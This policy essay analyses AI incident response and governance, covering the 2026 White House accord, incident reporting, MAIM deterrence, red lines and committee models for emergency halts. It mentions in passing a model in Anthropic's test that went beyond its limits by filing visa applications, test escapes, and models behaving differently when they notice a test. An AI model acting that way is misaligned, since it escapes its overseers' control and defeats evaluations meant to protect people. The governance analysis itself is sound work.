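President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The signatories agreed to meet regularly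 to develop standards.

These are mostly promises about what each company will do internally. The four layers include no duty to notify the other signatories of an incident, no common severity scale and no joint response procedure. The companies hire outside experts as auditors. Stan reports that Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. Michael's reporting system is a separate task, so the companies could report incidents to the federal government without learning much from one another.

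The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Some dates have since been set. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then.

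The dates are an improvement because outsiders can now check whether a company did what it promised on time. But no date applies to the audits, so a company could hire an auditor on December 31 and wait two years for the findings without missing a deadline.

NIST's May workshop involved a much wider range of people than the Forum or the accord. The resulting report, IR 8621, came out in November. NIST says it covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The agency's list of future work includes updating its standard guide to computer incident response, helping model developers prepare, and improving how people collect evidence and share information about incidents.

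The participants took on no duties to one another and have no forum to call when something goes wrong. Still, security teams in many companies already use NIST's guide. If the revised version includes common terms for AI incidents, it may help the grading step more than the accord has so far.

| Arrangement | Members | Duties | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | AI companies | Share information on vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities | Agreement among companies, with no public enforcer |
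| White House accord | Six AI companies, with the White House | Internal controls and checks, outside audits, board oversight, regular meetings on standards | No |
| NIST workshop and IR 8621 | More than 400 participants, no standing membership | None; participants advised NIST | No |

### Who should report, and what

Members of a shared body can respond only to incidents they hear about. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes three routes for reports. The law would require organisations to report certain incidents. Individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, under clear guidelines. The public, journalists and watchdog groups would have a separate, simple channel.

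Voluntary, mandatory and citizen reporting each make up for weaknesses in the others. CSET found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. A legal duty to report fixes some of that, but only for the events and organisations the law covers. Citizens may see harm that a company doesn't know about, though they rarely have the logs to explain it. In the visa case, a State Department clerk who noticed an odd application in May would have had somewhere to report it, if something on the form suggested a machine had filled it in.

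CSET proposes that incident reports go to an independent outside organisation and include a minimum set of common data, which agencies and private bodies could adapt to their fields. It also wants an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, find their root causes and recommend changes. Most designs for shared bodies lack such an agency, so their members would investigate themselves.

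Wei and Heim break the design of any incident reporting system into seven choices, drawing on nine industries with long experience of such reporting. They don't recommend a single system. The right-hand column below applies their framework to a shared response body, which they don't do themselves.

| Choice | Options | What would probably suit a shared body |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning, with penalties left to a regulator |
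| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Many reporters, one receiving desk |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety and security together, since early reports may not distinguish them |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazards, situations that expose them, near-misses, harm | Near-misses and harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for severe events, voluntary for the rest |
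| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What follows a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Rapid sharing among members |

The choices affect one another. For example, if a body keeps reports confidential to encourage candour, the public can't easily find out who made a mistake.

Volunteers already run public databases of AI incidents. Wei and Heim think these are a good first step but often lack the details others would need to learn from the incidents. Most of the leading contributors to the best-known database come from civil society, while companies have most of the missing details and have had little reason to share them.

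### Preparing for an emergency

The Athens Roundtable session brought together 36 experts from 12 countries in December 2025, including people from AI companies, national safety institutes and international organisations. The Future Society, which organised the session, cautions that its recommendations had notable support but not consensus. Participants thought that many organisations had response plans that staff had never practised, or had trained on so long ago that they had forgotten the procedures or AI had changed since.

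One proposal was a trusted intermediary like the information sharing and analysis centres in cybersecurity. It would collect sensitive reports from companies and governments, then pass on the lessons without naming the source. Regulators would organise joint exercises to find out which organisations depend on which others. Countries would set up secure channels for cross-border incidents and make their national systems compatible without making them identical.

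The recommendations also include emergency powers for governments, with written activation thresholds and named leaders. So even at a multi-stakeholder meeting, participants asked for some command. They seem to have wanted a shared body for learning and preparation, with a public authority ready to give orders if those weren't enough.

Chatham House, a London research institute on international affairs, proposes that governments draft a treaty before a crisis so that it is ready when one comes. Governments would settle its scope, main obligations and wording, leave some parts adjustable, and decide which existing institutions would enforce it. International bodies could also write emergency procedures within their existing mandates, which wouldn't need a new treaty.

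Chatham House's main example is an American-led draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used in cooling. The draft probably sped up agreement on the Kigali Amendment, which governments adopted in 2016, but it was ready years before they had the political will to use it. Chatham House accepts that political will in the moment still matters. Governments would have much less time to act if an AI agent were spreading through computer networks.

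Its proposals for emergency channels are better suited to an incident that develops over hours. Senior officials would have direct lines like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Companies would have their own lines to government and to firms up and down the supply chain, including energy and telecommunications companies. Allied countries' AI safety institutes would form joint rapid-response teams that could diagnose and help contain an incident. These teams would build on existing relationships, since the institutes already test models together and have agreements with leading developers.

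### The case for sharing

The best argument for a shared body is that no single party knows enough. Developers know how a model behaves in tests, and the businesses that deploy it see how it affects customers. Participants at Athens pointed out that confidentiality clauses often stop the two from comparing data. Wei and Heim give an example from aviation, where air traffic staff filed 7% of the reports in the US database of collisions with wildlife and added details to another 7% that others had also reported. A single reporting channel would have lost some of this information.

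However, a central commander could receive all those reports too, so the argument supports sharing information much more strongly than sharing decisions. Justifying shared decisions also requires an argument based on trust or legitimacy.

Companies may tell a friendly body things they would keep from an enforcer. Governments deliberately set up AI safety institutes without enforcement powers, partly because companies give them early access to models voluntarily and could withdraw it if the institutes had those powers. Participants at Athens recognised that this leaves the people with the best technical knowledge unable to compel a company to act, while many regulators who have that power lack the knowledge. They suggested formal links between institutes and regulators, which is sensible, although a company might be less open with an institute if it knew a regulator would learn what it said.

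Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts for *AI Security Priorities*. These experts ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among AI security priorities, and response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness. They ranked a national deterrence strategy first in importance, but it was meant to stop other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems, not to deal with a runaway agent. Some of the co-authors work for companies that sell AI security services. The rankings are also opinions about what would help, so they can't show that a shared body would respond well.

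A shared body's legitimacy depends on who its members are. Mengesha notes that companies resist costly limits unless they see the rules as fair, technically justified and equally strict for their competitors. A company that helped write an escalation threshold will find it harder to call the threshold arbitrary. The public also has an interest. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of groups called on the Trump administration to publish its framework for reviewing advanced models, arguing that Congress needed it to write laws and that the public must be able to oversee the government. Six chief executives and a few officials could share power and exclude everyone else, so having several members isn't enough to make a body legitimate.

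### Objections and replies

A shared body usually can't order a halt, but its members can agree beforehand when they will stop their own systems. Chatham House wants companies and governments to prepare synchronised responses, including model shutdowns, for when someone crosses an agreed red line. If members also had to post a bond, backing out would be expensive. These measures help with members who are careless or slow, but they do little about a member that has decided the alarm is false and would rather lose the bond than a training run, or about a company that never joined.

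Mengesha argues more generally that an imperfect mechanism now is better than a perfect one later, because institutions need time to learn. This is convincing if the imperfect mechanism leads to a stronger one. The signatories of the White House accord left room for later laws, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it a start. But Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump opposes. A voluntary body could make legislation seem less urgent, and the halt power might then never be created.

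Consensus also takes time, and Chatham House concedes that large multilateral forums will probably be too slow in an emergency. It proposes using them beforehand to agree on common terms and red lines, then relying on direct channels once a crisis begins. It also proposes that governments prepare temporary powers that take effect automatically under set conditions, subject to courts and public scrutiny. These preparations address the delay well when an incident resembles a planned scenario. When something unexpected happens, members will have to talk, and the only way to keep that short may be to let a small duty team decide for everyone, which would give the shared body its own chain of command.

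Company influence is harder to deal with. The companies own the models, hold most of the information and employ many of the experts. They also have a reason to prefer vague thresholds, which leave them room to bargain with regulators and respond to competitors. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up their own regulator. Such a regulator would have plenty of expertise, but the companies that bear the cost of a halt would also write the rules for it.

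As a safeguard, Mengesha proposes an independent panel with rotating members to write the scenarios and the standards for judging plans. The separate investigation agency CSET proposes would also help, because companies couldn't then decide among themselves why an incident had happened. Neither safeguard removes the companies' advantage in information. Giving an investigator the right to see the logs would reduce it considerably, but a law or a strong contract would have to back that right.

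The last objection is that sharing responsibility leaves no one accountable. Participants at Athens already saw this in the AI supply chain, where the developer, the company that adapts the model and the business that deploys it can each plausibly blame the others. A forum where they all share decisions could make this worse. Participants wanted governments to set minimum duties for each role and to consider strict liability for serious incidents, which would make a company pay even if no one proved it was negligent.

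If every member has filed a dated plan in the registry saying what it would do and when, an investigator can compare the plan with what happened and find out who failed to act. A chain of command doesn't automatically leave such a record. But Mengesha would let the authority restrict the filings to members and itself, because they may contain sensitive information, and outsiders can't hold members to plans they haven't seen. The charter could let an independent investigator open the filings after a serious incident, though some members, knowing this, would probably write vaguer plans.

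## Game theory: deterring dangerous AI projects with red lines

The main attraction of deterrence with red lines is that a government can threaten a rival that would never join a shared body or take orders from a foreign commander. This is why most work on AI deterrence concerns the United States and China. Strategists developed deterrence theory for nuclear weapons, and since early 2025 several writers have tried to adapt it to AI.

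A deterrent threat has to work before an incident, so it is little help once one has begun. Nobody appears to have tested such a threat on a real AI project, so the arguments about deterrence are only as reliable as their assumptions about how governments and companies behave.

### When compliance pays

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of the logic of deterrence in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). Carrying out a threat usually hurts the party that made it, so the other side has reason to suspect a bluff. Schelling's answer was commitment, in which the threatener visibly gives up the option of backing down, for example by staking its reputation. The threat also needs an assurance that those who comply won't be punished. A guard who threatens to shoot an intruder for taking another step must convince the intruder that standing still is safe, or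 the intruder has no reason to obey.

A working deterrent therefore has four parts: a forbidden act, a way to detect it, a threat that the other side believes, and an assurance that the deterrer will spare those who comply. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence, has a similar checklist of seven conditions. It adds that there must be no way to reach the unwanted result without crossing the line, and that the other side must respond to costs and benefits. The checklist should also include assurance, because much of the trouble with AI deterrence comes from problems with assurance.

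A short inequality connects the parts. Let *d* be the chance that the deterrer detects a violator and *f* the chance that it wrongly accuses someone who complied. Let *r* be the chance that it carries out the threat after an accusation, *S* the penalty and *G* the gain from violating. A violator can expect G − d × r × S. A complier gains nothing and still risks punishment, so it can expect −f × r × S. Compliance pays when

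(d − f) × r × S > G

Suppose the penalty is 100, the chance of detection is 0.6 and the chance of punishment is 0.5. If the deterrer wrongly accuses one complier in ten, the threat deters violations worth up to 25. If it wrongly accuses four in ten, the threat deters only violations worth up to 10.

A deterrer with poor intelligence could try to compensate by threatening a larger penalty. To get from 10 back to 25 in this example, it would have to raise the penalty from 100 to 250. But a larger penalty does more harm when it is imposed on someone who complied, and the other side may doubt that anyone would carry it out. If *f* is as high as *d*, no penalty works, because complying does not reduce the risk of being punished.

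Nobody can measure these numbers for a real AI project. The inequality also assumes that the parties care about average results, but a cautious government might give up a project over a small risk of disaster, and a frightened one might gamble. The inequality still helps show which part of a deterrent each objection undermines.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed it in "Superintelligence Strategy" in March 2025. They define superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain.

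They argue that if only one state had such a system, it might develop weapons that overwhelm its rivals, possibly including their nuclear deterrents, and the rivals couldn't rely on a promise that it wouldn't. It might also lose control of the system, which would threaten its allies too. Other states would therefore watch its AI projects closely and disable any that came too close to building one. A state that expected this would have little reason to try.

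The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder, starting with covert interference and open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. The other side would have a chance to back down at each rung.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer the main critics of MAIM and distinguish it from its namesake, the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM they threaten to act before a dangerous project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the target doesn't need to know who sabotaged it, since the risk of sabotage deters either way. This may be true, but nobody can question an anonymous saboteur about its evidence, so MAIM has no accountability when the sabotage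 is anonymous. The target may also not learn which of its activities prompted the sabotage.

The proposal combines a forecast with a recommendation. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the forecast into three claims, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China will expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone has superintelligence | About 70% |
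| If so, China will attack and delay American AI development by at least six months | About 60% |
| If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying these gives about 25%. This treats the claims as largely independent, although Delaney points out that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show how a plan can be unlikely to happen even when each step looks plausible.

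The recommendation is for states to make the arrangement more stable than an improvised one by discussing their red lines and escalation ladders in advance, building data centres away from cities, not hardening them heavily against sabotage, and eventually letting each other inspect them.

### Seeing a rival's project

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that the United States and China would often misread each other. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it was racing ahead, and recommend sabotage, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. That would be a false alarm, the kind of error *f* measures. They might also miss a new model design that needed few chips, and such misses would lower *d*.

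Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but they are imperfect signs of progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had cost much less to develop than leading American ones, partly because of better algorithms, which don't show up in satellite images of data centres. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions the common assumption that a great power would recognise the critical threshold before a rival crossed it.

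Spying makes up for some of this, but an agent who can see how far a rival has got can often steal the work too, so the rival can't easily tell monitoring from theft. Arnold also expects states to spread false information that understates their progress. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the narrow range of security in which MAIM works: projects must be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists and criminals, but open enough for rival states to look in and interfere.

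Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They want inspections and technical checks on where chips are, which would make espionage less important. Their first point is fair, but a state's threat won't deter if the state can't tell violators from compliers, whatever causes the poor visibility.

Inspections would help a lot, because they would both raise *d* and lower *f*, but they are hard to get. "Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that the threat of sabotage will give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state needs to see a violation before it can credibly threaten to punish one. Hendrycks and Khoja think that states will prefer mutual visibility to an all-out race, and that fear of sabotage will give them a reason to establish it. Such a bargain seems possible, but only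 if both governments are alarmed before either is far ahead.

### Where the line lies

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford says nuclear deterrence works partly because its red line is clear, since a nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else. MAIM's main candidate for a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems do AI research without human help, each generation designing the next.

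A red line against automated AI research is hard to enforce because research can be automated gradually. A laboratory can hand over coding to AI first, then running experiments, then choosing them, and no single step looks like a reason for an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. MIRI adds that a company can approach the line without aiming at automated research, because a model that is better at programming will probably also be better at AI research. Giving a model better tools after its main training can also make it much more capable, in ways its developers don't foresee.

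The critics also doubt that states would have time to respond. David Abecassis argues that a recursion could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier red line if this one proved too late.

They also reply, more generally, that a deterrent doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. Courts also enforce vague standards such as "reasonable" conduct. If talks between governments fail to make a line clear, the first mild act of sabotage would make it clear.

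The cyberattack example is weaker than it looks. A state that shuts down another country's power grid knows what it has done and is unsure only about the response, whereas a government with dozens of AI projects may not know whether one of them has crossed the line. Vagueness about the response can make people careful, but leaving the forbidden act vague also puts those who are trying to comply at risk of punishment. Courts can use vague standards partly because the accused can defend themselves before being punished.

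MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Inspectors can count buildings and chips more easily than they can judge how independent an AI researcher is. But such a line would also delay harmless and valuable uses of AI. In the inequality, this earlier line improves *d* and *f* but raises *G*, because a violator would gain new medicines and economic growth as well as military power.

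### What sabotage takes away

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise what may be the most basic objection. A state loses its AI programme whether it obeys the threat or defies it and is sabotaged, so it might as well try to keep the programme.

The inequality supports them. If sabotage only deprives a violator of the prize it sought, *S* equals *G*, and compliance is worthwhile only if (d − f) × r is greater than 1, which is impossible because d, f and r are probabilities. The penalty must also include other losses, such as wrecked hardware, wasted money or damage outside the AI programme.

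Sabotage might not even deny a rival all the gains from its AI project. If developers notice that someone has corrupted a training run, they can restart it from a saved copy. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have hit. Computing hardware spread across many organisations and locations would be even harder to disable, since some operators would notice the attack and switch off their machines in time. MIRI concludes that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it, and that a state would have to threaten wider punishment to deter a determined rival.

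Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's leading projects are very exposed. They need billions of dollars of equipment in data centres that would be hard to put underground because they are so large and hot, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Delaney adds that a saboteur could plant malicious code in a model, or merely claim to have done so, and the model's owner might then be afraid to use it for military work. But Delaney also expects that a country under attack could move its training to hardened sites or spread it across many of them. Dispersal would cost money and delay the training.

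Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state that refused to stop, since it would slow that state down, make it spend money on protection and reveal its intentions. This is reasonable, but it falls short of deterrence, because the state would still be pursuing its project and its better defences would make it harder to sabotage next time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

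### Escalation and assurance

Sabotage based on false information could start a war. Arnold describes how each side's fear might increase the other's. Each government expects the other to attack if it believes a breakthrough is close, so each has a reason to attack first, and each knows that the other is thinking the same. Waiting for better evidence feels reckless when missing a real breakthrough would mean permanent defeat. Nuclear powers have had false alarms too, but they were usually looking for missiles, which are easier to recognise than a research result.

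Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. They also say that the escalation ladder makes war less likely than unplanned attacks would. The ladder helps with errors if its lower rungs are reversible. A company can recover from a mistaken cyberattack on a training run within weeks, while the governments talk, but no comparable recovery is possible after a mistaken missile strike.

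Assurance is harder, because a state that complies may still be behind a rival, and it must believe that the rival will neither attack it nor exploit the lead. Delaney considers an American promise not to overthrow China's government and finds it hard to imagine one that would still bind the United States once it was dominant. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

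Some of the alternatives try to reduce the problem so that smaller threats are enough. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also relies on resilience, hoping to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which needs AI projects to stay vulnerable, so a country can't apply both approaches to the same data centre.

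Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that restraint is the rational choice for each country in any case. If they are right, *G* is small or negative, and governments need a way to reassure each other more than a way to punish. But both governments would have to see the payoffs the same way.

Manheim (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*. States would publicly agree to punish a defector by more than it gained, because the advantage from breaking an agreement could be enormous. A future superintelligence would also have a clear record of what people wanted done about the defection that created it. The proposal addresses the size of *S* relative to *G* but does nothing about wrongful accusations, which would do more harm.

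### Red lines by agreement

States could also agree on red lines, so that any state accused of crossing one has already accepted it. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments to reach an international agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed the call, including former heads of state.

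Briefly's *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance*, a summary of a Computerworld article, lists possible bans on AI in nuclear command, lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and undisclosed impersonation of people, as well as on AI systems that copy themselves without permission or that nobody can shut down immediately. The last two resemble the control incidents an emergency body would handle. According to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, the letter suggests, but doesn't demand, that states draft the red lines, scientists publish standards for checking them, and negotiators eventually produce a binding treaty.

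The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* describes another session of the December 2025 Athens Roundtable, where 76 experts from 16 countries tried to define such red lines more precisely but again did not reach consensus. For loss of control, participants discussed banning AI systems that update themselves continuously without human approval, and denying advanced models access to the hardware they run on and to large financial services. These limits are easier to check than a ban on "dangerous AI", because an auditor can inspect a system's permissions.

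Other red lines depend on what a model can do, and these were harder to define. Participants suggested testing for dangerous manipulation abilities by comparing the results of people alone, people with AI, and AI alone, but someone must still choose the threshold. They noted that any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary because companies already used AI to improve AI. A model may also behave differently when it notices a test, which would reduce *d* even for an inspector with full access.

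One proposal would license independent organisations to check models against safety requirements set by governments. A company whose model failed the check could lose its licence to operate. This proposal is the most complete deterrent in the Athens discussion because it includes both an inspector and a penalty.

| Proposal | Forbidden | Who verifies | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Bids for dominance, such as fully automated AI research | Rival states, by espionage and perhaps inspection | Sabotage, rising to military attack |
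| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Dangerous uses and behaviours, for governments to define | Undecided | Undecided |
| Athens licensing proposal | Failure to meet government safety requirements | Licensed independent organisations | Penalties, possibly including loss of licence |

As of early December 2026, governments do not appear to have reached the agreement that the Global Call wanted by the end of the month, despite many appeals. In September, for example, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). He also wanted independent verification and common safety limits (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026).

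Later that month, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). An agreement without the United States would leave out the country where many of the leading AI developers are based.

On 23 November, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near-misses. The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and that companies must be held accountable, according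 to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Guterres was asking governments to start within a year on measures that the Global Call's signatories had hoped to have in operation by then.

The Athens participants had expected something like this. They thought working through existing laws, public purchasing rules and coalitions was more realistic than waiting for a treaty. They also warned that red lines without technical verification could become purely symbolic.

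### Deterring companies

Companies are easier to threaten than states. A government can fine a company, and a court can make it pay damages, without risking a war. The company can also defend itself before being penalized, which lowers *f*, though a high standard of proof will let some violators escape punishment.

Liability, the duty to pay for harm, is a limited deterrent because it usually requires someone to have suffered harm and to trace it to the company. The visa applications from Anthropic's test probably gave nobody much to sue over, although the model had plainly gone beyond its limits. A red line can carry a penalty for the act itself, whether or not it harms anyone.

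A company also can't pay more than it owns. Suppose an accident would do damage worth 100 but the company is worth only 30. In the earlier example, with one false accusation in ten, a penalty of 30 would deter gains up to 7.5, while a penalty of 100 would deter gains up to 25. This limit matters most for catastrophes, where the damage could exceed the value of any company. Revoking a company's operating licence can work better, because it takes away future profits before the catastrophe happens.

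Companies can also resist. Athens participants expected them to lobby, threaten to withdraw their services, and avoid countries with strict rules. The participants also expected governments and companies to claim national security exemptions. A government that thinks it is racing China may hesitate to close one of its leading laboratories, and the company will know this, so *r* may be low even when the law is strict.

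A regulator could discourage companies from hiding incidents by punishing concealment much more heavily than the incident itself. Suppose the fine is 10 for a reported incident and 100 for a hidden one. If the regulator discovers 60% of hidden incidents and punishes half of those, hiding one costs the company 30 on average, so reporting is cheaper. If it discovers only 20% and still punishes half, hiding also costs 10 on average, and the company gains nothing by reporting.

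## Formal models: missed incidents and false alarms

Wrongful accusations weaken a deterrent, and every response body has a similar problem with false alarms and missed incidents. Better reviewers make fewer mistakes of both kinds. The rule for combining their judgements also affects how many they make, and a government or company can write that rule into a charter.

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) introduced the standard model, which compares ways of choosing investment projects. Its reviewers are fallible and can pass on only a verdict of good or bad. The model fits incident response if the "project" is an emergency halt. Approving a bad project is then a false alarm, and rejecting a good one is a missed incident.

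### A worked example

Suppose each reviewer votes to halt with probability *p*, independently of the others. If two reviewers must both agree, the chance of a halt is p². If either of the two can order a halt, both must decline to prevent it, so the chance is 1 − (1 − p)². If a majority of three must agree, either all three vote to halt (p³) or exactly two do (3p²(1 − p)), so the chance is 3p² − 2p³.

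Each formula applies twice, once to real incidents and once to harmless events. Suppose each reviewer catches 80% of real incidents and flags 10% of harmless events, and that 5% of signals are real. Then 1,000 signals include 50 incidents and 950 harmless events.

| Rule | Real incidents caught | Harmless events halted | Missed incidents per 1,000 signals | False alarms per 1,000 signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
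| One reviewer | 80% | 10% | 10 | 95 |
| Two sign-offs | 64% | 1% | 18 | 9.5 |
| Either of two | 96% | 19% | 2 | 180.5 |
| Majority of three | 89.6% | 2.8% | 5.2 | 26.6 |

The percentages for a single reviewer are invented, and nobody seems to have measured them for people who judge AI incidents. The example shows how much the decision rule changes the result even with the same reviewers. Requiring both reviewers to sign off misses nine times as many incidents as accepting a sign-off from either one, but the either-one rule raises 19 times as many false alarms.

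The best rule depends on what the mistakes cost. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a missed incident cost *R*. The expected losses per 1,000 signals are:

- two sign-offs: 18R + 9.5
- majority of three: 5.2R + 26.6
- either of two: 2R + 180.5

A majority of three beats two sign-offs when 12.8R is more than 17.1, which means R is above about 1.3. It beats either-of-two when 3.2R is less than 153.9, which means R is below about 48. A majority of three is therefore the best of these rules if a missed incident is between about 1.3 and 48 times as bad as a false alarm.

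That range is wide, but serious incidents could easily fall outside it. If a false alarm takes a chatbot offline for an afternoon and a missed incident leaves an agent uncontrolled in a hospital network, R could be in the thousands, and either reviewer alone should be able to stop the system.

The range also depends on the share of signals that are real. Majority rule is best for R between about 70 and 2,500 if one signal in 1,000 is real, but between about 0.07 and 2.5 if half are. So a body can't be sure which rule suits it if it doesn't know how common real incidents are, as was the case after the test escapes of summer 2026.

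As a shortcut for choosing between the two-person rules, Sah and Stiglitz also suggest asking what the body should do when its reviewers disagree. In the example, the reviewers disagree about 187 of 1,000 signals, of which 16 are real and 171 harmless. Halting on a split vote is worthwhile if 16R exceeds 171, which means R must be above about 10.7. A body that would halt on a split vote does not need to wait for the second opinion once the first reviewer has raised the alarm.

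### How many votes to require

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) models a committee of *n* members that acts when at least *k* of them agree. A larger committee has more possible values of *k* to choose from. Requiring more votes always reduces false alarms and increases missed incidents.

With five of the reviewers above, the results are:

| Votes needed out of five | Real incidents caught | Harmless events halted |
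|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 41% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 94.2% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 73.7% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 0.001% |

The bottom row shows a serious problem with running a shared body by consensus. If five members each catch 80% of real incidents and all five must agree, together they catch only about a third. Real members would talk and might persuade one another, which the model doesn't allow, but a single member with a reason to hold out could also block a halt forever.

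Requiring two votes out of five looks much better for dangerous incidents. It produces fewer missed incidents and fewer false alarms than a single reviewer or the either-of-two rule. If 5% of signals are real, it has the lowest expected loss of the five rules when R is between about 27 and 970.

Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that a committee should require no more than roughly a majority to approve a project if two conditions hold. Its members must be more likely to reject a good project than to approve a bad one, and approving a random project must be profitable on average. In the example, the first condition holds because reviewers miss 20% of incidents and wrongly flag 10% of harmless events, and the second holds when R is above 19. Both conditions seem plausible for severe AI incidents, though the first would fail for reviewers who panic easily.

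### What "hierarchy" means in the model

Sah and Stiglitz use "hierarchy" to mean serial approval, in which each level sees only what the level below has approved and the organisation acts only if the top level approves too. They call the opposite arrangement, in which any one unit's approval is enough, a "polyarchy". Both terms refer to approval rules rather than rank.

A commander who hears every signal directly and can halt a system alone is a single reviewer, who in the example catches 80% of real incidents and has a 10% false-alarm rate. If the duty engineer and the commander can each order a halt, the chain of command works like the either-of-two rule. If a report has to convince an engineer, then an agency head, then a minister, it works like three sign-offs and catches only 51% of real incidents. The organisation chart therefore doesn't show whether a chain of command is prone to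 false alarms or to missed incidents.

An official may have the sole legal power to halt a model but learn of an incident only if the company decides to report it, so the company's approval is in effect also required. If the company recognises and reports 80% of real incidents, and the official recognises 80% of those reported, the official acts on 64% of real incidents. Letting employees or outsiders report directly means that an incident the company does not report can still reach the official.

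What the reviewers are asked to approve matters just as much. Halting a training run is harder if the halt requires two sign-offs, and easier if continuing the run requires them, as with the rocket-launch rule.

Deterrence can also turn into a polyarchy. Three rival states might each watch an AI project, and any of them could sabotage it. If each state wrongly flags 10% of harmless projects, independently of the others, a harmless project has a 27% chance of being attacked by mistake, even if no state is especially reckless.

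Sah and Stiglitz think that a commander's ability to delegate doesn't make command at least as good as every other design. Someone with the right to intervene also has a duty to intervene when necessary, and must therefore keep gathering information and second-guessing subordinates. A hierarchy works like a polyarchy only if those at the top firmly commit not to interfere. In an AI incident, a commander who lets engineers halt systems alone therefore shouldn't ask them to phone first.

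### Mixed structures

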